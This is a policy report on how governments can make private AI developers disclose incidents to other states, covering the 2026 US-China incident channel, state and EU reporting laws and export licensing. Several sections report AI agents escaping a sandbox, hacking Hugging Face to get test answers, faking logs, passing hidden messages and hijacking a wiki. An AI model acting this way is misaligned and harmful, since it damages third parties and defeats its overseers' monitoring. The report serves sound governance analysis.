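# How far governments can commit private AI developers to transparency towards other states

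## Why is it hard for a state to reassure others about AI that private firms own?

Interstate transparency is the practice of reassuring another state by giving it information about activities on one's own territory. Governments have done this for decades with troops, missiles and nuclear material. Advanced AI is harder because governments mostly do not own the systems that worry other states. A handful of frontier AI developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold the models and the computing records behind them, and are the first to learn when something goes wrong. These firms compete with one another and treat much of this information as trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's home government, the government of the state where it is based, can often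 tell other states only what it has first obtained from the company.

The United States and China ran into this difficulty in the autumn of 2026, when they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

### The agreement of September 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing accepted within a week, as Xi's state visit to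 Washington ended.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes nearly matching texts published by the two governments. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", throughout and said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government wrote "AI".

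In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct line for prompt alerts about serious incidents, as Newsroom America reported in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Chinese government's public summary included the incident channel but mentioned neither testing before release nor human judgment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for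 AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the two sides should discuss next, still described the round as set for that month. Neither government had publicly reported a session by 5 December. The presidents' hour together in Shenzhen might count as the promised exchange, since nobody defined that exchange in September. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in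 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The United States and China have not agreed on when to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Experts have worked on that question outside government. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to discuss a framework that sorts AI risks into tiers. They worked through scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two governments have not announced a shared scale for AI risks.

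Nobody has said publicly who will staff the line. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, as Wallstreetcn reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. How the recipient of an alert should respond is also unsettled. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

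### The path of one notice

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients, EconoTimes reported. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing might have found an intrusion into a government health system, coming from American servers, that nobody had claimed. A call from Washington over the channel, explaining that a company's test had gone wrong, would then help a great deal.

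Before Washington can make the call, someone at the company has to notice the problem. The model was running in an internal exercise, so no customer or regulator was watching. Staff have to decide that the problem is more than a bug, and then executives and lawyers have to decide to tell the government. They have reasons to wait. A report can bring lawsuits and investigations, frighten customers, and show competitors what an unreleased model can do. If the weakness is still unfixed, each extra person who knows about it adds some risk. The company may also not know yet what happened. Some places have laws that require reporting, but these cover only some firms and some events.

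Then the notice reaches an official in an agency that neither government has publicly named. The official has to judge the company's account, largely on the company's own evidence, decide whether the incident matters to another state, and clear the message with colleagues who will want to know what it reveals. A counterpart in Beijing then has to find someone who understands the message and decide whether to believe it. A notice about a Chinese model would pass between the same officials in the opposite direction.

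A company's initial choice whether to report an incident also affects what the other state can infer from silence. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials think there is a one-in-five chance that an American laboratory has had a serious incident this year. If firms reported every incident and the US government forwarded every report, a year without a notice would reduce that estimate to zero. If firms reported only half of their incidents, a silent year would reduce it to one in nine (0.1 divided by 0.9). Chinese officials would then learn rather little from the silence, even if the US government were entirely honest. Some doubt would remain at any reporting rate below 100%, and Chinese officials would have to guess the rate.

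In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The article identifies private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the proposed US-China alert system.

### Armies and laboratories

Diplomats call arrangements like the incident channel confidence-building measures. These are arrangements, often non-binding, that states use to reduce mistrust, such as notices, data exchanges or hotlines. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system could work as one and was easily within reach. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also argued in its favour that the two sides need not trust each other strategically beforehand, only acknowledge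 that they share vulnerabilities.

The classic measures come from the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, extended the notice to 42 days and allowed participating states to demand inspections. The closest precedent for the AI channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.

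In all of these, governments reported on their own forces. A defence ministry that announces an exercise knows how many troops are involved because it gave the order, and it can dismiss an officer who misreports. The other side can count tanks from a satellite.

At the same September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both presidents command their armed forces, so they can order them to follow this memorandum and the November understanding about humans in military decisions. The AI incident channel, however, depends on what employees of private companies see in private data centres and choose to report.

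Governments can fail to communicate with each other even when they command the forces involved. Lim and Kok recalled that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Private ownership of AI adds another point at which communication can fail.

### What a treaty would change

Neither September text is a treaty. Making them treaties would strengthen the promise, but it would still bind only the two states. The United States would have to notify China, while OpenAI would have no obligation to China and would owe the US government only what American law or its own contracts required. To get what it needs from a company, a government has to legislate, attach conditions to a licence, or buy the information.

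Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Article 46 allows a narrow exception where a state's consent manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule about who may conclude treaties. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials have long accepted much of it as customary law. So if a president promised notices by treaty and Congress was then unwilling to make companies report, the United States would be in breach, and China would not have to accept Congress's inaction as an excuse.

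Governments manage this exposure partly by choosing what kind of promise to make. An obligation of result commits a state to an outcome, such as China receiving a notice of every serious incident. If a company hides one, the state is in breach, however hard it tried. An obligation of diligence commits a state to serious effort, which here means passing adequate rules, enforcing them and forwarding what it learns. A state that does all this has kept its promise even if a company hides an incident from it.

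International judges have explained what diligence requires of a state when private firms do the work. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that a sponsoring state must "ensure" that its contractor complies, but is not answerable for every violation. The state must adopt laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. If it does, it is not liable for damage the contractor still causes.

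For AI, a home government can honestly promise diligence rather than a result. This is less reassuring, because the other state learns that rules exist but not whether an incident happened. Each state could instead promise to forward every incident "of which it becomes aware". Any government can keep that promise of result, but it gives governments a reason not to ask firms about incidents.

### What reassures a rival may also help it

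Even a government with full command of its AI companies would hesitate over how much to tell other states. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained this hesitation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to assure the other side that the monitored state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, for example by learning where the weapons are and how to destroy them. If the least openness that would reassure a rival exceeds the most that a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman traced the problem through the interwar arms competition among the great powers, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

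When a private firm owns the AI, its competitors limit what it is willing to reveal, and that may be less than the state would disclose. A credible account of how a model escaped its test environment would probably describe the model's abilities, the test and the safeguards that failed. Chinese officials might want those details, but so would Chinese laboratories and the developer's rivals at home. American officials already suspect that Chinese firms and the Chinese state work together in this area. Lim and Kok reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, probably with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. Whether or not it is true, an American company that reads it will not assume that a Chinese ministry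 would keep a notice confidential.

A state can notify another about an incident without revealing much about the AI model involved. For example, it could say, "A model from one of our companies entered your network on Tuesday, and the company has shut it down." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested a similar starting point, with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. But such a notice may not reassure the state that receives it, because a government covering up its own attack could send the same one.

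I think the reply mostly succeeds for incidents that affect the recipient's own systems, because Chinese engineers could check the message against their own logs. It works much less well for an incident that stays inside the laboratory, such as a model deceiving its testers, because the recipient has nothing of its own to compare the message with. It hardly helps with testing before release, the other item on Bessent's list. Abiri observed in Caixin that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong, and proposed that the two governments next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Reassuring another state about that requires some account of what the developer did and what the tests found.

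### Four tests

A home government that wants to reassure other states about private AI has to collect the information, check it, pass it on, and keep the arrangement going. The incident channel makes each of these tasks harder.

Collecting information comes first because every other step depends on it. If the June exercise had touched a Chinese system, the US government could have warned the Chinese government only if OpenAI had reported the intrusion or American agencies had found it themselves. Neither government has said what its developers must report into the channel, or how quickly.

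Checking a company's declaration matters because a government that forwards it to another state is vouching for it, and vouching for a false one makes the government less credible in the next crisis. In the Medicare case, OpenAI offered reassurance by stating that it had no evidence of access to patient records. To check that claim before repeating it to a foreign ministry, an official would need logs and people able to interpret them. Both countries still lack institutions with technical expertise in frontier models and authority over them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

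A government may be unable to share even a verified report with another state. Trade-secret law may limit what officials can disclose, and security officials may object to describing a weakness that American systems also have. Without an agreed list of reportable events, someone in Washington has to decide on and defend each message to Beijing.

Keeping the arrangement going may prove the hardest of the four. The two governments held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames its reliance on generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials. The new channel depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng reported. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank,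 told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability durable. American support for dialogue also has limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The companies have to keep taking part too, and a firm that reports an incident and then reads about it in a competitor's marketing is unlikely to volunteer the next one.

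## What can American and European governments order AI developers to disclose?

When an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, no federal law required the company to tell the US government. Congress has never passed a statute that makes AI developers report what their models do. California has had such a law since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has gone further, and since August 2026 its officials have been able to demand a developer's documents, get access to its models and fine it if it refuses.

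### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places extra duties on "large" developers, those whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Foreign governments can read the public documents, but they would learn more from the confidential summaries, which concern models that outsiders mostly cannot test. However, the firm writes the assessment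 and may choose a different "reasonable schedule" for sending the summary instead.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
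- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An ordinary report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain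 statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat the four categories almost word for word. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still sets a shorter deadline than California's. A developer must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. That office must also agree to any change in the quarterly schedule.

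The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The bill gives no separate start date for these reports, so they should begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. Safety frameworks and compulsory outside audits follow in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

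Under these laws, only a state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty for hiding an incident, and only large developers can incur it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the allegation and blamed ambiguous wording in the framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

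### The European Union's wider net

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules.

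Under the EU rules, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

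The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also give the AI Office a safety report on each model before they put it on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the longest deadline for a first report is 15 days, that signatories must update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and that a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta refused, so it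 has to satisfy the Act's vaguer standard in some other way.

The AI Office can also request information from developers, a power that American states mostly lack. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that information requests and, "where necessary, access to models" would become mandatory from August 2026. The AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period until August 2027.

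| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Who must report incidents** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
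| **Which incidents** | Weight theft or loss of control with death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, critical infrastructure failure, rights violations |
| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| **How fast** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
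| **Regular confidential filings** | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same | Model report before release, under the Code |
| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Britain still has no AI law that requires developers to report to the government, although the government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body, examines models that developers agree to show it, but cannot compel a firm to hand over a model or a report.

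### The federal gap

The US government once demanded reports from AI developers under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to require information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it for compulsory surveys of defence suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

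Biden's order applied this survey power to AI. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order is no longer in force, but the Illinois law uses the same main threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out, and so do California's and New York's laws.

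The Commerce Department began collecting answers in early 2024, and that September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, companies would have declared any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about security, weights and test results, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

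The draft rule would have given Washington notice of large training runs before they start, which no state law provides. A president who knew of runs six months ahead could have offered another state advance notice of them, much as European governments gave 42 days' notice of their troop manoeuvres. The rule was weaker on accidents because it set no deadline for reporting them, so officials would have learned of one mainly if they asked the right question that quarter.

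Opponents argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, and that a president should not use it to regulate software. No court settled the argument. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting programme before the draft rule was finished. The statute did not change, so Trump or a later president could order the surveys again, provided that section 705 is in force. Congress authorises that section only for limited periods. The term it set in 2018 ended on 30 September 2025, and the power has since depended on extensions.

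Congress has not written a replacement. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have made developers submit advanced systems to an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying them, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. It did not become law. The White House has put more effort into limiting state regulation of AI. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. That December Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them. After the Mythos model showed how many software flaws AI could find, officials briefly considered compulsory review before release, but the June 2026 executive order made it voluntary.

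### State files and federal diplomacy

Under American law, the compulsory reports go to state offices, but only the federal government can speak for the country abroad. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent before they enter into any agreement with a foreign power. States do talk to foreign governments, and California has signed non-binding climate memoranda with Chinese authorities. But if a Californian official told the Chinese government about an AI incident, Chinese diplomats would have to ask whether the federal government endorsed the message.

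All three laws let state officials forward incident reports to the federal government, but none requires it. In California and Illinois, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they do. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities". No federal agency has a legal duty to receive these reports, assess them or decide whether to tell another country about them. An employee who works on the risk of such incidents at a Californian developer may also take evidence of a serious danger directly to a federal authority, and the firm may not punish them for it. This is the only way SB 53 can bring information to the federal government without the help of a state official or the company.

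The delays add up. If a developer in San Francisco discovers on 1 March that one of its models escaped its control and caused an injury at a Chinese port, and the danger has passed, the company can lawfully wait until 16 March to report. The Office of Emergency Services then has no deadline for deciding whether to forward the report, and someone in Washington has to interpret it. Bessent expects the channel with Beijing to carry prompt alerts. New York's 72-hour deadline would suit that better, but it would shorten only the first step, the developer's report to the state.

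If the Trump administration overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would eliminate the country's only compulsory incident reports on frontier AI. The state laws already allow for a federal replacement. State officials can recognise a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies the state's incident-reporting rule too. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits, and in New York the developer would send the state copies of its federal reports. Congress could therefore have developers report to the federal government without making them file under conflicting rules.

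The European Commission both collects the reports and has diplomats. But it is seldom the developers' home government, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

### The breach of Hugging Face

An accident tested these laws in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, using stolen credentials among other methods.

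Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, showed that the company had missed warning signs. Before the attack, its models had been exploiting flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it does not start while a firm overlooks the evidence.

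An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. California officials concluded that the company did not have to report the breach to them. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

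Snow was clearly right about three of the four categories. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception of the developer, is less clear. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages, which around 1,200 of them found, and had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. A developer could still argue that the episode did not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute does not explain how to measure one. Snow spoke more than two weeks before the METR report came out. In September a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to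 make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but the answer would probably have been the same under them because they use the same four categories. The 72-hour deadline applies only to events that fall within the definition.

The European rules reached further. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to apply to an attack carried out by a signatory's own models. But the AI Office could not enforce the Act until 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Tech Policy Press's *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that a European association of smaller technology firms called the timing an uncomfortable coincidence.

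Another case may show how strictly the Commission reads "without undue delay". In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI has since filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson said that such reports were "not just a tick-box". The incident was not public until Reuters reported it.

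Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. OpenAI (2026) named METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike as its outside reviewers, with its own safety committee overseeing the work. It asked METR and Redwood to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the two agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Other governments would probably want to know both before they accepted an American assurance that the problem was fixed.

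Public authorities got involved later and had less access. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. In September Senator Hawley began his own inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Members of Congress had already asked for key records, with little success. Prosecutors can eventually compel evidence with subpoenas, but they are building cases about past conduct, while a foreign government that wants to know whether its own systems are safe needs an answer within days.

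### How narrow should the threshold be?

Critics of the state laws think the summer's events proved them right. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed several of SB 53's incident categories to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. As a result, a developer may have no duty to tell the state when it loses control of a model that breaks into another company. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

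Earlier bills defined reportable incidents more broadly. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own initiative. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a similar test, which amendments removed in 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill's wording supports his view, although OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

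GovAI's brief proposes extending the reporting rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests a trial of safe harbours, which would legally protect firms that report early and candidly. US aviation has had similar protections for decades. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time. The system works partly because pilots gain more by reporting than by staying silent. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but reporting gives a developer no protection from lawsuits or investigations.

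The case for narrow reporting thresholds is stronger than the summer's events suggest. Developers constantly run tests in which they try to make models misbehave, and if they had to report every success, state offices would receive more reports than they could handle. KQED describes one such test, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and reached the wider internet. A rule would have to distinguish the breakout the researcher requested from what the model did beyond it. Broad rules can also discourage companies from examining their own models closely, because they would have to report what they find. Each report also describes a weakness, so a large collection of them would be a target for theft.

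Politics was another reason. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. CSIS found the same pattern across the country, where the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. Defenders also see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, sets out this view, but it too calls on California to make sure that it receives enough information on serious incidents.

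Newsom's office answered the critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", which is only partly true of the thresholds. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take it up on its own initiative.

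California could widen the rule to require a notice whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer system. That would have covered the Hugging Face, German wiki and Medicare cases, while leaving out models that misbehave inside a sealed test. The rule would also be easier to apply than one about "materially increased" risk, because officials could check the victim's logs for evidence of an intrusion. And it would capture the incidents that other governments most need to hear about, since a model may enter their systems next.

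The rule would still miss a model that deceives its testers without getting outside the developer's systems, but for now the reporting gap is larger. California can publish its first annual summary of incidents, with company names removed, from January 2027, and Chinese officials will be able to read it. If it reports no critical safety incidents in 2026, they will know from the Hugging Face case that this is weak evidence that nothing serious happened.

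## What can export licences make AI developers do?

Congress has not required AI developers to report incidents to the federal government, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control what they export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods, software and technology that firms may not send abroad without a licence. It can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Those conditions may require a firm to certify who its customer is, check the customer's own customers, meet a security standard or file regular reports.

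Licensing gives officials more leverage than the Defense Production Act surveys did, because a chip maker that ignores a licensing officer's question loses the sale. Officials can also change the conditions quickly, because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from the public notice and comment that most regulations require. The main limit is that a licence covers only what crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. A developer that trains a model in Texas on chips it bought in the United States, and keeps the model there, has little need for an export licence.

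### Chips in exchange for information

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), large data-centre operators could avoid applying for each shipment by becoming "validated end users". Firms based in the United States or 18 close partners could get a universal status that covered sites in most countries. Other firms could get a national status for one country at a time. In return, the bureau would have received:

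- a count, every six months, of the advanced chips at each facility, including chips that operators had moved, lost, damaged or resold
- a list of current customers, every six months, from operators with national status
- 180 days' notice before universal operators shipped chips to a new data centre, and 60 days' notice before they moved chips between countries
- a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor that each operator met a demanding federal security standard
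- notice of any condition that an operator had failed to meet

Operators would have had to keep records for five years and let officials review them on site. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could show that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

These reports would have shown Washington where much of the world's AI computing power was and who was renting some of it, but they would not have covered the models that customers trained, the results of safety tests, or accidents. They resemble the troop counts that European states exchanged in the Cold War, and a government could share totals from the reports without revealing how any model works.

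The rule also put pressure on other governments. It capped the computing power that most countries outside the partner group could import between 2025 and 2027, and a country could double its cap by giving Washington formal assurances. A firm could get national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and could lose that status if either government ended it. Foreign governments would therefore have had to answer to Washington, to some degree, for private data centres on their territory.

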